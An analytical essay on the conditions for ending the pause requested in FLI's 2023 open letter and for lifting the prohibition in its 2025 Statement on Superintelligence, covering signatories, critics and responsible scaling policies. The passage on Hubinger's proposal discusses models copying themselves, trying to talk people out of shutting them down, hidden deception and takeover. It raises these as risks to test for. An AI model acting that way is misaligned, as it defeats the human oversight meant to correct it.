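# Conditions for resumption in the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence

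## What are the two documents, and what did each ask for?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit founded in 2014, campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI). It has twice collected signatures for a halt to some part of AI development. Its March 2023 open letter, "Pause Giant AI Experiments" (the pause letter), asked AI laboratories to stop their largest training runs for at least six months. Its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence (the Superintelligence statement), a single sentence, called for a prohibition on building AI that far outperforms every human at nearly everything.

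Both documents set conditions for resuming development. The pause letter would let developers go ahead with powerful systems once there was confidence that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. The Superintelligence statement would keep its prohibition in place at least until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be safe and controllable, and the public supported it. FLI did not specify in either text what would count as meeting these conditions or who would decide, so nobody could recognize when they had been met, and a halt would end for some other reason or not at all.

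### The pause letter of March 2023

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on "all AI labs" to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. Training is the long computation that turns data into a model's abilities, and GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest language model, released earlier in the month the letter was published. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs could not arrange a pause quickly, they wrote, governments "should step in and institute a moratorium".

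The 2023 pause letter asked laboratories and independent experts to use the six months to write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. It also asked developers to work with policymakers on seven governance measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm, and a system of auditing and certification. The letter cited OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and said that point had come.

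Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the 2023 pause letter. They consulted the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs, according to the institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). The other signatories did not help draft the letter and first heard of it when FLI asked them to sign.

The pause letter covered less than its critics sometimes supposed. It did not apply to AI research in general or to products already on the market. The Future of Life Institute limited the request in its FAQs to "frontier runs" by the largest developers, a very small pool of companies. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached, so the frontier moves whenever somebody trains a better model. The letter's threshold, however, is fixed at GPT-4. In March 2023, a system more powerful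 than that would have been a frontier model more or less by definition. Today it need not be, and a laboratory that followed the letter literally would have to stop work on systems well behind the leaders.

The line was also vague when FLI drew it, because the letter contains no measure of "powerful". In its FAQs, FLI said that total computation is a good proxy for how powerful a model is, and that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold, but it gave no number. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause" (quoted in Meyer, 2023, *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*). He was right about this, although FLI could have added a compute threshold fairly easily, since a company knows roughly how much computation it is about to buy.

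FLI's page dates the pause letter 22 March 2023, but the public launch came a week later. Kahn (2023) reported the letter early on 29 March in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, and Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter pleading for safer* gives the same date for the signature of Bengio, Mila's founder. FLI had circulated the text under embargo, and somebody shared it on social media before the embargo ended. The earlier date may refer to the embargoed version.

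The leak also led pranksters or worse to add people who had never signed, and FLI had to tighten its checks. Within days it nonetheless counted more than 1,800 chief executives and more than 1,500 professors among the signatories. FLI said that not all of them agreed with the whole text, so a signature count doesn't show how many people agreed with a particular clause. The total later passed 30,000, as TAG24 noted in *Left, right, and faithful unite in coalition demanding human control over AI*.

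No major AI company paused. Elon Musk, the best-known signatory, was quietly founding his own AI company at the time, according to Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'*. A year after the letter, the Future of Life Institute (2024) had given up on the AI developers it had first addressed. It wrote that they had shown their main commitment was to speed and competitive advantage, and that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside" by lawmakers.

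### The extinction-risk sentence of May 2023

On 30 May 2023, between FLI's two documents, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. The statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It didn't ask anyone to stop anything, which attracted people who had not signed the pause letter, including Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, defended the statement's brevity to Meyer, saying that people might otherwise "object to small details".

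FLI seems to have learned from this. Its 2025 text takes the demand for a halt from the pause letter and the format from the Center for AI Safety, with a short preamble followed by one sentence. Both organizations' preambles state their purpose in nearly the same words, to create "common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who hold the view in question. The format leaves out the small details, which are most of what an administrator would need for a prohibition with conditions.

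### The Superintelligence statement of October 2025

The operative text of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* is 30 words long. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until the two conditions hold. It sets no time limit, lists no protocols and proposes no program of regulation.

The Statement on Superintelligence was released on 22 October 2025, although some of FLI's own pages give other dates. FLI gave the October date in its newsletter, the Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence*. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and Nolan's *Prince Harry, Richard Branson, Steve Bannon, and ‘AI godfathers’ call on AI* (2025) both appeared that day. FLI's list of open letters dates the statement 22 September 2025. The press release by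 FLI's press contact, Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on*, is dated 27 March 2026, although its first sentence says FLI is launching the initiative "today".

Bloomberg Government credits FLI with organizing the statement, and the page with the text names no individual drafter or addressee. "We call for a prohibition" leaves open who would impose it, and readers interpreted it differently. The headline on Nolan's report had the signatories calling on AI labs, and Castanet likewise took Google, OpenAI and Meta to be the targets. Max Tegmark, FLI's president and a professor at MIT, also looked to government, telling reporters that he wanted to stigmatize the race to superintelligence until "the U.S. government just steps in". His reading fits the wording better, because a company can pause its own work, but only a state, or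 several acting together, can prohibit the work of others. It also fits FLI's turn to lawmakers in 2024. Still, one government's prohibition would leave developers elsewhere free to continue, and the statement doesn't specify whether the prohibition should be national or international.

The signatories did not all describe the request in the same terms. Russell wrote that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures. That is softer than the text he signed. He may have meant that every dangerous industry has to show safety before it operates, and that nobody calls this a ban on aircraft or medicines. The difference matters in practice because a safety requirement suggests a regulator who reviews applications, which a prohibition might not provide.

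FLI sought signatories from a wide range of backgrounds. Bengio and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed both documents. Hinton joined them in 2025, as did Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck from the American right, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Other signatories included evangelical leaders, a papal adviser on AI, the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland. According to FLI's newsletter, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta also signed. Tegmark wrote to the chief executives of all the major American developers but did not expect them to sign.

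The Future of Life Institute (FLI) website showed 31,810 signatures for the pause letter and 134,015 for the Superintelligence statement in a copy from 3 August 2026. The second figure is doubtful, because FLI's separate site for the statement showed 71,390 in a copy from 26 July 2026, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. FLI does not explain the difference of more than 62,000 on either page. An FLI page online in February 2026 also showed exactly 134,015, so that counter does not seem to be live.

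The early growth points toward the lower figure. The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) reported just over 800 names on launch day. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 a little later, and FLI's count was almost 65,000 by about the end of October. A slow rise from there to 71,390 is plausible. A doubling by February is possible but would need explaining. Either way, the statement drew at least twice as many signatures as the letter.

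### What counts as superintelligence

The pause letter would have stopped a few known companies from taking a step they were about to take. The Superintelligence statement applies to only one kind of system, so its reach depends on how that system is defined, and FLI has published two definitions.

The statement's preamble describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". In the press release, Hardin defines it as AI "capable of outperforming all humans at most cognitive tasks", which omits "significantly" and replaces "essentially all" with "most".

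A system that beat the best human at sixty of a hundred cognitive tasks, often narrowly, and trailed at the other forty would be superintelligence under the press release's definition, so the prohibition would cover it. It would fall far short of the preamble's definition, which requires it to win by a clear margin at all but a few of the hundred. AI systems tend to be very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find easy, so a developer could meet the release's definition long before the preamble's. Bengio says in the same release that frontier systems "could surpass most individuals across most cognitive tasks within just a few years". The release's definition is the same except that it says "all humans" instead of "most individuals". The release's wording would prohibit something close to the present direction of the industry, while the preamble's would leave a good deal of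 room for models more capable than any that existed when the statement came out.

The preamble's definition has the better claim to govern, since it is on the page where people signed. But it is not part of the 30-word statement, which often appears without it. FLI's own newsletter printed the statement with no definition, and reporters supplied their own. SiliconANGLE's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development* (2025) presented the request as a halt to artificial general intelligence, which it described as AI that does many tasks better than humans. That definition would prohibit even more than the one in the press release. Nolan used a narrower definition, technology that could exceed the intelligence "of all of humanity". This treats "all humans" as everyone combined, whereas the preamble more naturally means each person individually.

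"Development" is no clearer. If the word refers to a company's aim, the prohibition would cover any laboratory that says it is working toward superintelligence, however modest its current model, and the preamble does mention companies with that "stated goal". If it refers to the result, a laboratory may not know that a training run is prohibited until the run is over and somebody has tested the model. This was less of a problem for the pause letter, because a developer can estimate computation in advance, but not performance on essentially all cognitive tasks.

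These worries were fairly remote in October 2025 and are less so now. In 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving", as Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns*. Legislators have started to write their own definitions. In September 2026 the British member of parliament Alex Sobel presented a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as "a system that could disempower state authorities", according to Common Dreams in *'Don't Wait, Regulate'*. This definition depends on what a system could do to a government, regardless of how many tasks it outperforms humans at. A system that was very good at hacking and persuasion but little else might meet it, yet would not be superintelligence under either of FLI's definitions.

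## What would have ended the 2023 pause?

FLI's pause letter did not specify what would end the pause. It contains a minimum length, a test of confidence, a plan for safety protocols and a list of new institutions, and a reader could take any of them as the condition for resuming. A laboratory that stopped training when the letter came out could have resumed in late September 2023 if it followed only the minimum length, but it would probably still be waiting if it required every institution on the list.

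### Four possible endings

The time limit is the easiest of these to check, but "at least 6 months" sets only a minimum. People could sign that clause whether they thought six months would be plenty or thought it would take decades to learn to build these systems safely.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote in bold type that developers should build powerful AI systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. This sentence states a principle for all powerful systems at all times and doesn't mention a pause, though many readers would take it as the condition for ending one. FLI calls for the pause in the next paragraph, after the word "therefore", which makes the lack of confidence the reason for pausing. It would be odd to resume while that reason still held, but FLI didn't say so. It also didn't say who "we" are, and the laboratories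 might already have been confident.

FLI added that the confidence must be "well justified" and must increase with the size of a system's potential effects. That makes a single moment of resumption hard to imagine. Evidence good enough for a model that writes slightly better code than GPT-4 would not be good enough for one that could run a research laboratory by itself, so developers would have to make their case again at each large step, which is closer to a permanent licensing system than to a pause. FLI also endorsed OpenAI's suggestion that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computation used to create new models. Laboratories that followed the letter would therefore have resumed development under such a limit.

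The requirement that effects be positive is separate from safety and may be harder to meet. One of the letter's rhetorical questions is whether we should "automate away all the jobs, including the fulfilling ones". A controllable model could still do that, and no safety protocol would settle whether the result was positive.

The audited safety protocols come closest to a condition for ending the pause, because any system that followed them was supposed to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". However, FLI described the protocols as work to do during the pause, and didn't say that the pause would continue if the work was unfinished or if the experts concluded that no protocol could meet the standard. Auditors can also confirm that a laboratory followed a protocol without knowing whether the protocol was adequate.

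FLI's letter called on developers to help policymakers "dramatically accelerate" work on governance institutions "in parallel", but this wording does not require the work to be finished.

The precedents in the letter don't help much either in working out what would have ended the pause. In a footnote, FLI listed human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which gives pathogens new or stronger abilities) and eugenics as technologies on which society had "hit pause". Eugenics is a poor model for a temporary pause because it isn't meant to resume. FLI's FAQs give a better example, the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, after which the scientists resumed their work.

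### Reasonable doubt and unreasonable risk

"Beyond a reasonable doubt" is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) attached a footnote to the phrase that claims "ample legal precedent" and gives one example, the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries. FLI quotes the principles as requiring that AI systems "function appropriately and do not pose unreasonable safety risk". The principles are a weak legal precedent because they are recommendations, not law, and they set a different standard from proof beyond a reasonable doubt.

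The letter uses "reasonable" to describe how sure somebody has to be, while the OECD's principle uses it to describe how much risk is acceptable. Suppose engineers have no real doubt, based on long records, that a machine will injure one user in a million. A regulator could well call that risk reasonable. Now suppose they believe that a new machine is harmless but see one chance in ten that they have missed a fatal fault. A juror with that much doubt ought to acquit, yet a developer could still argue that the risk was reasonable if the machine was useful enough, because people usually judge a risk partly by what they get in return. The OECD's wording is therefore weaker, and a developer could satisfy it while falling well short of the sentence that the footnote is meant to support.

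The two can be combined if "safe" means free of unreasonable risk and developers must establish this beyond a reasonable doubt. That standard would be coherent and stricter than the OECD's. Regulators would still have to choose how much risk to allow and how much certainty to require, and risk thresholds and safety cases address these choices. FLI didn't spell out this reading, and its next two documents support different interpretations.

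### What FLI added in the spring of 2023

In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said its "central hope" for the six months was that the competing companies would use the time to coordinate on how to proceed more safely. It said the governance measures would "undoubtedly" take longer than six months, but that a pause could help channel the political will for them. This could mean either that FLI didn't intend the institutions to be complete before training resumed, or that it expected a pause much longer than six months.

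Another answer in the FAQs works only if the pause is short. FLI responded to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that a six-month pause "is not long enough" for that. This is a fair reply for six months, but it doesn't address the open-ended pause that FLI's safety argument needed. That pause would last until developers could prove safety to something like the standard of a criminal court, which might take many years.

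In *Policymaking in the Pause*, a brief for governments dated 12 April 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) said it had asked laboratories to pause "until they have protocols in place" that ensure their systems are safe beyond a reasonable doubt. This is the clearest exit condition FLI gave for the 2023 pause. The brief also repeats the six-month minimum, which suggests that the pause was meant to last at least six months, and longer if the protocols were not yet in place.

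The rule is also stricter than the letter, which more than 20,000 people had signed by then. The new sentence omits the outside experts, so a laboratory might simply announce that its protocols were in place.

FLI's first recommendation to governments also relied on outside experts. It called for mandatory third-party auditing and certification of general-purpose models, models trained with large amounts of computation, and models whose use was likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. Accredited auditors would use a range of benchmarks to test each system for risks, including its possible use as a weapon and unethical behavior. They would certify it only if the developer could show that it had taken "appropriate measures" against those risks. The developer would also have to disclose any "residual risks deemed tolerable" and follow established protocols for minimizing the harm from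 them. FLI suggested basing the process on the European Union's draft "conformity assessments", which check that high-risk products meet set standards.

This is a sensible scheme, but it wouldn't have ended the pause, because the certificate would permit deployment and the pause was on training. A developer can't submit a model to auditors before training it. The standard is also lower, because a system with disclosed and tolerable risks is not obviously "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

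FLI also didn't specify who would decide whether a risk was tolerable. In the same brief, it criticized the US government's voluntary framework for AI risk because it let organizations "accept" the risks they created for society. FLI's scheme would have had a similar flaw if developers judged their own residual risks. FLI presumably meant the auditors to decide, or the national AI agencies it also recommended. Those agencies would follow a blueprint by Anton Korinek that let them set the threshold for oversight and act on the risks they found.

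Another recommendation does apply before training. FLI wanted governments to make access to large amounts of specialized computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment, with a detailed plan for minimizing the risks. Chips would alert regulators to large unauthorized training runs. This requirement comes at the right time, but the only condition for meeting it is "completion" of the assessment. FLI didn't say what should happen if the results were alarming.

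The most usable version of "beyond a reasonable doubt" in the brief concerns lawyers and financial advisers, who have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests. FLI proposed that anyone who used AI in such work should have to show, beyond a reasonable doubt, that the system would observe duties of loyalty and care "comparable to their human counterparts". The proposal specifies who must provide the proof and sets a benchmark, but that benchmark can't be applied to a training run larger than any before it, which has no human counterpart.

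FLI conceded that governments might not be able to carry out all its recommendations within six months, and wrote that AI governance would "extend far beyond any pause". So the institutions were probably not a condition for ending the pause, at least as FLI understood its letter.

### The six months run out

On 21 September 2023, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) marked the letter's six-month anniversary with a statement, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The headline implies a fixed six-month term, but the letter asked for "at least" six months. In any case, the pause "never materialized", as FLI wrote in its newsletter, *Our Pause Letter, Six Months Later*. FLI added that the race between the companies had, if anything, intensified. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) likewise reported that the work was "still charging ahead", but suggested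 that the organizers might be winning a longer fight over public opinion.

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) didn't check which of its conditions had been met. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who had signed the letter, came close to doing so in a comment that FLI printed with its statement. He wrote that no new laws had passed and no major company had committed to transparency about its training data. He also wrote that nobody had found a way to stop language models from making things up or to guarantee that they would behave ethically. If he was right, a pause that had begun in March and depended on proof of safety would have had to continue.

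By September FLI was instead asking governments to require licenses for deploying powerful systems. Developers would get a license by proving that their systems were "safe, secure, and ethical". Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, said in the same statement that leaders needed the ability to "steer and halt development when it becomes dangerous". The licensing request puts the burden of proof on developers, who must show that a system is safe, while Aguirre's puts it on governments, which must recognize danger before they halt development. If nobody has good evidence either way, the developer gets no license, but the government doesn't halt development either.

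Tegmark later reversed the order of events. He told the Guardian, in remarks that appear in The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*, that more powerful models had to stay on pause until they could meet "agreed-upon safety standards", and that agreeing on the standards would "naturally cause the pause". In March, the pause was supposed to give experts time to write the standards. In this version, governments adopt the standards first, and the pause ends for each developer when that developer meets them. This improves on the letter because it specifies how the pause ends and doesn't depend on rival companies all stopping at once, though it does depend on somebody agreeing on the standards.

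Tegmark's model was the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell new medicines in the United States. In *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, Albergotti (2023) pointed out to him that it may already be too late once there is a system to test. Tegmark answered that biologists need government oversight even to do research on dangerous viruses, so he evidently wanted the standards to cover development too. However, the licenses in FLI's own statement that week were for deployment.

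### How many signatories expected a pause

Tegmark also told Albergotti that he "was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". He said his main goal had been to make people feel safe discussing whether to slow down. This may be hindsight, since he said it after no pause had happened, but evidence from the spring supports his account.

In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) asked early signatories why they had signed. They wrote the paper for a course at MIT, and it was not peer-reviewed. They emailed the first hundred signatories with public addresses. They also emailed nearly every early signatory connected with MIT, hoping that colleagues would be more likely to answer. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions through interviews and online forms, and they spoke personally with 21 signatories.

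Almost none of these people had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, said he had neither expected nor hoped for one and didn't believe any other signatory had expected one. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line" of the letter. Others wanted a pause but thought it unrealistic. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, called stepping back "a particularly wise decision". Most had signed to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public.

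The study's sample is small, and about three quarters of the people emailed for it did not take part. Most of the interviews took place in late April and early May, when no laboratory had paused, so some interviewees may have revised their memories of what they expected in March. The study is therefore decent evidence that many early signatories didn't count on a pause, but poor evidence of how common that view was among the 30,000 or so people who eventually signed.

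Signatories used the forms to rate whether a moratorium was necessary and whether it would happen, but the forms had no question about what should end one. The interviews suggest that their answers would have differed widely. James Koppel told Struckman and Kupiec that no system more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, and that people should not pursue powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of eradicating humankind. Perilli, who signed the same letter, didn't want OpenAI or any other company to stop what it was doing, as long as somebody could scrutinize the training data and methods. If the letter had included an exit clause precise enough to apply, one of them probably wouldn't have signed. Few people expected the pause to begin, so FLI had little reason to lose signatories over how it should end.

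### Critics who asked about the exit

Some readers took the request seriously and wanted to know how the pause would end. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist spending the year at OpenAI to work on the theory of AI safety, put four questions to the signatories in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, a March 2023 blog post written in a personal capacity. He thought extreme caution "far from absurd" and said that one major tragedy caused by a generative model might be enough to persuade him.

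He asked why the pause should last six months and not six weeks or six years, and when anyone would know that it was safe to resume, "or at least that the risks of pausing exceeded the risks of scaling". FLI never considered that second test. In the letter, waiting has no downsides, so any serious doubt is a reason to wait longer, and the doubt may be just as serious after six months. If waiting does have downsides, such as slower medical research or a smaller lead over careless rivals, a pause could reasonably end while some doubt remained.

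Aaronson noted that people with stricter views than FLI's could say what would end a pause. By Aaronson's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had just called for a complete shutdown, would allow scaling to resume when, and only when, researchers understood AI well enough to explain mathematically why it would do nothing bad. Aaronson disagreed with Yudkowsky but found the position consistent. The condition may be impossible to meet, but everyone would know that it hadn't been met.

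Alexis Hunt, a reader commenting under Aaronson's post, gave a more practical reply. Hunt would have paused for 18 months, long enough for governments to write rules and short enough to make them hurry. Hunt thought it would be safe to resume once the rules covered the "known unknowns", the dangers people can already name, and called it "utterly incoherent" to insist on knowing all the others first. Hunt also warned that too short a deadline would have to be extended, and that nothing would then prevent further extensions. This proposal is a good answer to the fear of an endless pause, but it does less to address FLI's greatest worry, that large models would develop abilities nobody had predicted.

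Altman's complaint that the letter lacked technical detail was about where to pause, which concerns the start of a pause more than its end. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) answered in its FAQs that computation could mark that point, and *Policymaking in the Pause* adds that governments can measure it relatively easily. But OpenAI had not released the figure for GPT-4, so FLI had to rely on an outside estimate. Only OpenAI could say exactly how much computation "more powerful than GPT-4" implied, so Altman could have supplied some of the missing detail himself. His complaint is stronger when applied to the end of a pause. A regulator can use a compute threshold to decide when to start a pause, because it identifies models large enough to worry about, but not when to end one, because it doesn't show that a model is safe.

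The most developed criticism came from Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (October 2023). Hubinger disclosed at the top that he was a researcher at Anthropic and had helped draft its responsible scaling policy (RSP). An RSP commits a developer to stop scaling up its models when they reach certain dangerous capabilities, and to continue only when its protective measures are good enough. Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause "presumably" has a resumption condition in mind, and should campaign for RSPs to include it. He argued that someone with no such condition wants a stop rather than a pause, which he sympathized with but thought unrealistic.

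Hubinger's proposal depends on two kinds of test. A capabilities evaluation measures whether a model could do something if it tried, for example copy itself and keep running without human help. He thought developers could already run these evaluations reliably, with careful engineering. Nobody knew how to robustly run a safety evaluation, which measures when a model would actually try to do something, for example whether it would ever try to talk people out of shutting it down.

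In Hubinger's plan, developers would at first rely on capabilities evaluations, which can show that a model is too weak to take over. Governments would then turn the companies' commitments into law. He hoped that by the time models might be strong enough to take over, researchers would be able to inspect their inner workings well enough to rule out hidden deception. A company that couldn't pass such an evaluation would have to stop scaling until it could.

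The plan has stated triggers, while the letter had only one, set at GPT-4. The plan's condition for resuming is complete only for weaker models. For models that might take over, Hubinger wanted RSPs to contain "an explicitly empty hole" until the science had been developed. That is more honest than a confident phrase, and a company would at least know that it may not proceed. But Hubinger had no more idea than FLI did of what evidence should allow the most dangerous training runs to go ahead.

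Several people made roughly this point in the replies to *RSPs are pauses done right*. One would resume when scientists had a much clearer idea of how to build general AI without a large risk of extinction. This commenter argued that a pause had to stay nebulous for now because nobody could yet turn that condition into a benchmark. Another worried that demanding concrete criteria would push people to measure whatever was easy to measure. A third defended the letter's "at least 6 months" and was asked, "When if ever does the pause end?" The commenter conceded that the criteria for ending it "may very well resemble RSPs", but wanted a moratorium until countries had accepted such policies internationally. The two sides then agreed on most of the conditions for ending a pause, but disagreed about whether to pause before or after writing them.

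In early 2025, a commenter objected that Hubinger had claimed too much for voluntary promises in the title, and that only RSPs backed by regulation came close to a pause done right. Hubinger's plan did include government enforcement, but the companies adopted their policies with little of it.

*We're not ready*, a forum post on pausing and responsible scaling, favors a pause and states when it should end. The pause ends when it is clear how to go "some amount further with negligible catastrophic risk", and begins again before the risk stops being negligible. Its author thought this cycle of short advances and new pauses might plausibly take decades. The rule resembles FLI's demand for confidence that grows with a system's potential effects, but unlike that demand, it specifies when to stop and when to start. To apply it, a regulator would still need a number for "negligible".

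## What would lift the 2025 prohibition, and how do its conditions differ?

The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition "not lifted before there is" broad scientific consensus and strong public buy-in. Each condition is necessary, so public enthusiasm can't make up for scientists' doubts, or the reverse. But meeting both wouldn't oblige a government to lift the prohibition. A government could accept that both conditions held and still keep the prohibition without contradicting the text, perhaps because it feared mass unemployment.

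Many readers will take the sentence to mean "until", and FLI encouraged that reading. In the press release, Hardin describes a prohibition "until the technology is reliably safe and controllable, and has public buy-in". Under that wording, a developer could fairly complain if the conditions were met and the prohibition stayed in place, but the statement's phrase "not lifted before" gives no grounds for that complaint.

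The statement has no time limit either, so the prohibition continues if nobody acts. The word "lifted" suggests a single event that applies to everyone. The statement has no provision for letting a careful developer go ahead while holding back a careless one, or for restoring the prohibition if scientists changed their minds after an accident.

### What scientists would have to agree on

Scientists would have to agree that the development of superintelligence "will be done safely and controllably". The word "will" makes this a prediction about what developers will do, which is harder to establish than what they could do. For example, researchers might find a reliable way to control superintelligence that adds a year to each project. Scientists might then all agree that developers can build it safely, but expect at least one company to skip the extra year to beat its rivals. The condition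 would not be met, even though researchers had solved the technical problem.

Computer scientists can judge whether a method of control works, but they have no special knowledge of whether a company under commercial pressure would use it, or whether inspectors would notice if it didn't. Whether development would be safe also depends on the rules that replace the prohibition. Scientists might expect safe development under strict licensing and disaster under no rules, so governments would have to settle the new rules before anyone could say whether the condition had been met. FLI's statement doesn't mention these rules.

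"Safely" and "controllably" are separate requirements. A superintelligence that obeyed its owner perfectly would be controllable, but it wouldn't be safe if the owner wanted to make a new pathogen. Another might never hurt anyone but still be uncontrollable because it ignored every instruction to shut down. The prohibition would cover both, so even a benevolent system would need to be under human control.

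FLI also didn't specify whose control would count. *The Perpetual Technological Cage*, a forum post, considers a future in which laboratories keep superintelligence under their own control, and warns of "a global, perpetual monopoly on power". Scientists could honestly call that outcome controllable. They might call it unsafe if they thought safety included political freedom, but few computer scientists use the word that way. The public buy-in requirement is a better safeguard against such a monopoly, because most people would be outside it and have good reason to refuse.

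FLI gave no figure for how much risk "safely" allows and didn't specify which public's buy-in matters. Several signatories offered their own interpretations, which differ considerably.

### How signatories read the conditions

Stuart Russell has the most lenient reading of the statement, that it only asks for adequate safety measures. On that reading, a developer with such measures could presumably go ahead without broad scientific agreement or public support. The Center for AI Safety read the same text as a call for a "Superintelligence Moratorium".

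Yoshua Bengio set a much higher standard for safety in the press release, where he said scientists must work out how to design systems that are "fundamentally incapable of harming people, whether through misalignment or malicious use". Misalignment means that a system pursues goals its makers didn't intend. Bengio's "safely" therefore covers harm from people misusing a system that follows instructions, as well as harm from a system that doesn't follow them. Taken literally, this standard is so strict that even ordinary tools such as kitchen knives would fail it. He was less demanding about the public, who he said should have "a much stronger say" in decisions. This is weaker than requiring buy-in, because people can have a say in a decision and still be overruled.

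Zvi Mowshowitz explained why he had signed in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. He wanted the risk that everyone dies or that humanity loses control of the future to be "very low. Not zero". He doubted that anyone could ever prove a superintelligence safe, and thought developers would have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as they do with most things, because not building it also has large downsides. This is the most practical of the readings, though "very low" would still have to be quantified.

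Jon Wolfsthal, a former National Security Council official, would prohibit release "until and unless developers and their funders know" that the technology can't escape human control. Under his wording, the companies would judge their own work, though he probably didn't intend that. His condition also restricts when a system may be "unleashed", whereas the statement restricts development.

For other signatories, no evidence could satisfy the conditions. The actor Stephen Fry said that superintelligence would "by definition" be a power that people could neither understand nor control. If he is right, scientists could reach the required consensus only by mistake. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called creating superintelligent machines dangerous, immoral and "completely unnecessary", and a good safety record would address only the danger.

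Mowshowitz, Russell, Bengio and Fry all signed the same 30-word statement, but they could disagree about whether it permits a particular superintelligence. If a future panel found a one-in-a-million chance that the system would cause a catastrophe, Mowshowitz might well accept that risk, and Russell might call the safety measures adequate. Bengio's wording would still exclude the system because it would be capable of harm, and Fry would think the panel had misunderstood the question.

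Mowshowitz also thought the prohibition should cover any action with a substantial chance of directly creating superintelligence. The statement's loudest critics said superintelligence would not arrive for years, so he argued that, by their own forecasts, a reasonable version of the policy would have little effect until then. Another signatory, commenting on a forum copy of his post, argued that the prohibition should start earlier, because anyone who had built AI at a general human level could turn it into superintelligence by adding hardware. Someone replied that there probably wasn't enough agreement for that yet.

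### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) returned to the two conditions within months. On 4 March 2026, Hardin (2026) announced a set of AI principles in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, from a coalition of faith groups, labor unions, conservative media figures and progressive organizations. FLI's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which sets out the principles, calls for prohibiting superintelligence "until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably" and strong public buy-in.

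FLI made two changes in what looks like a restatement, and both make the prohibition easier to lift. It replaced "will" with "can", so the careless company in the earlier example would no longer prevent the prohibition from being lifted. It also replaced "not lifted before" with "until", so the prohibition would be expected to end once the conditions held. FLI doesn't explain the changes, and they may just be the more natural way to write the sentence.

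Others have made similar changes. Bloomberg Government reported that the signatories of the 2025 statement wanted a ban until superintelligence "can be deployed safely". Another group's undated appeal, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, also uses "can be done". The Declaration's website, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), uses stricter wording in its summary of a poll, saying that Americans want superintelligence prohibited "until proven safe". The fuller account of the poll shows that respondents were asked about consensus that it "can be done" safely. Proof is a far stricter test than consensus, and few signatories are likely to have noticed that they were supporting different rules. A legislator who wanted to adopt FLI's condition would have to choose among these versions.

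The 2025 wording is more likely to reflect its signatories' views, since they signed a single sentence. The Declaration's signatories agree only "with the spirit" of more than thirty principles. This is an honest way to handle a long text, but we can't tell how many of them would insist on "can" or "will".

Besides restating the conditions, the Declaration calls for "pre-development review and independent oversight" of highly autonomous systems when it isn't obvious that people can control them, by a body with "genuine authority" to prohibit them. The 2025 statement gave no one such a role. However, the Declaration doesn't make this body responsible for deciding whether scientists agree or the public has bought in. Another principle is that major transitions in work and society need "democratic support", not merely a decision by a company or government. This is the nearest FLI has come to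 explaining buy-in, and it suggests that a government couldn't give it on the public's behalf.

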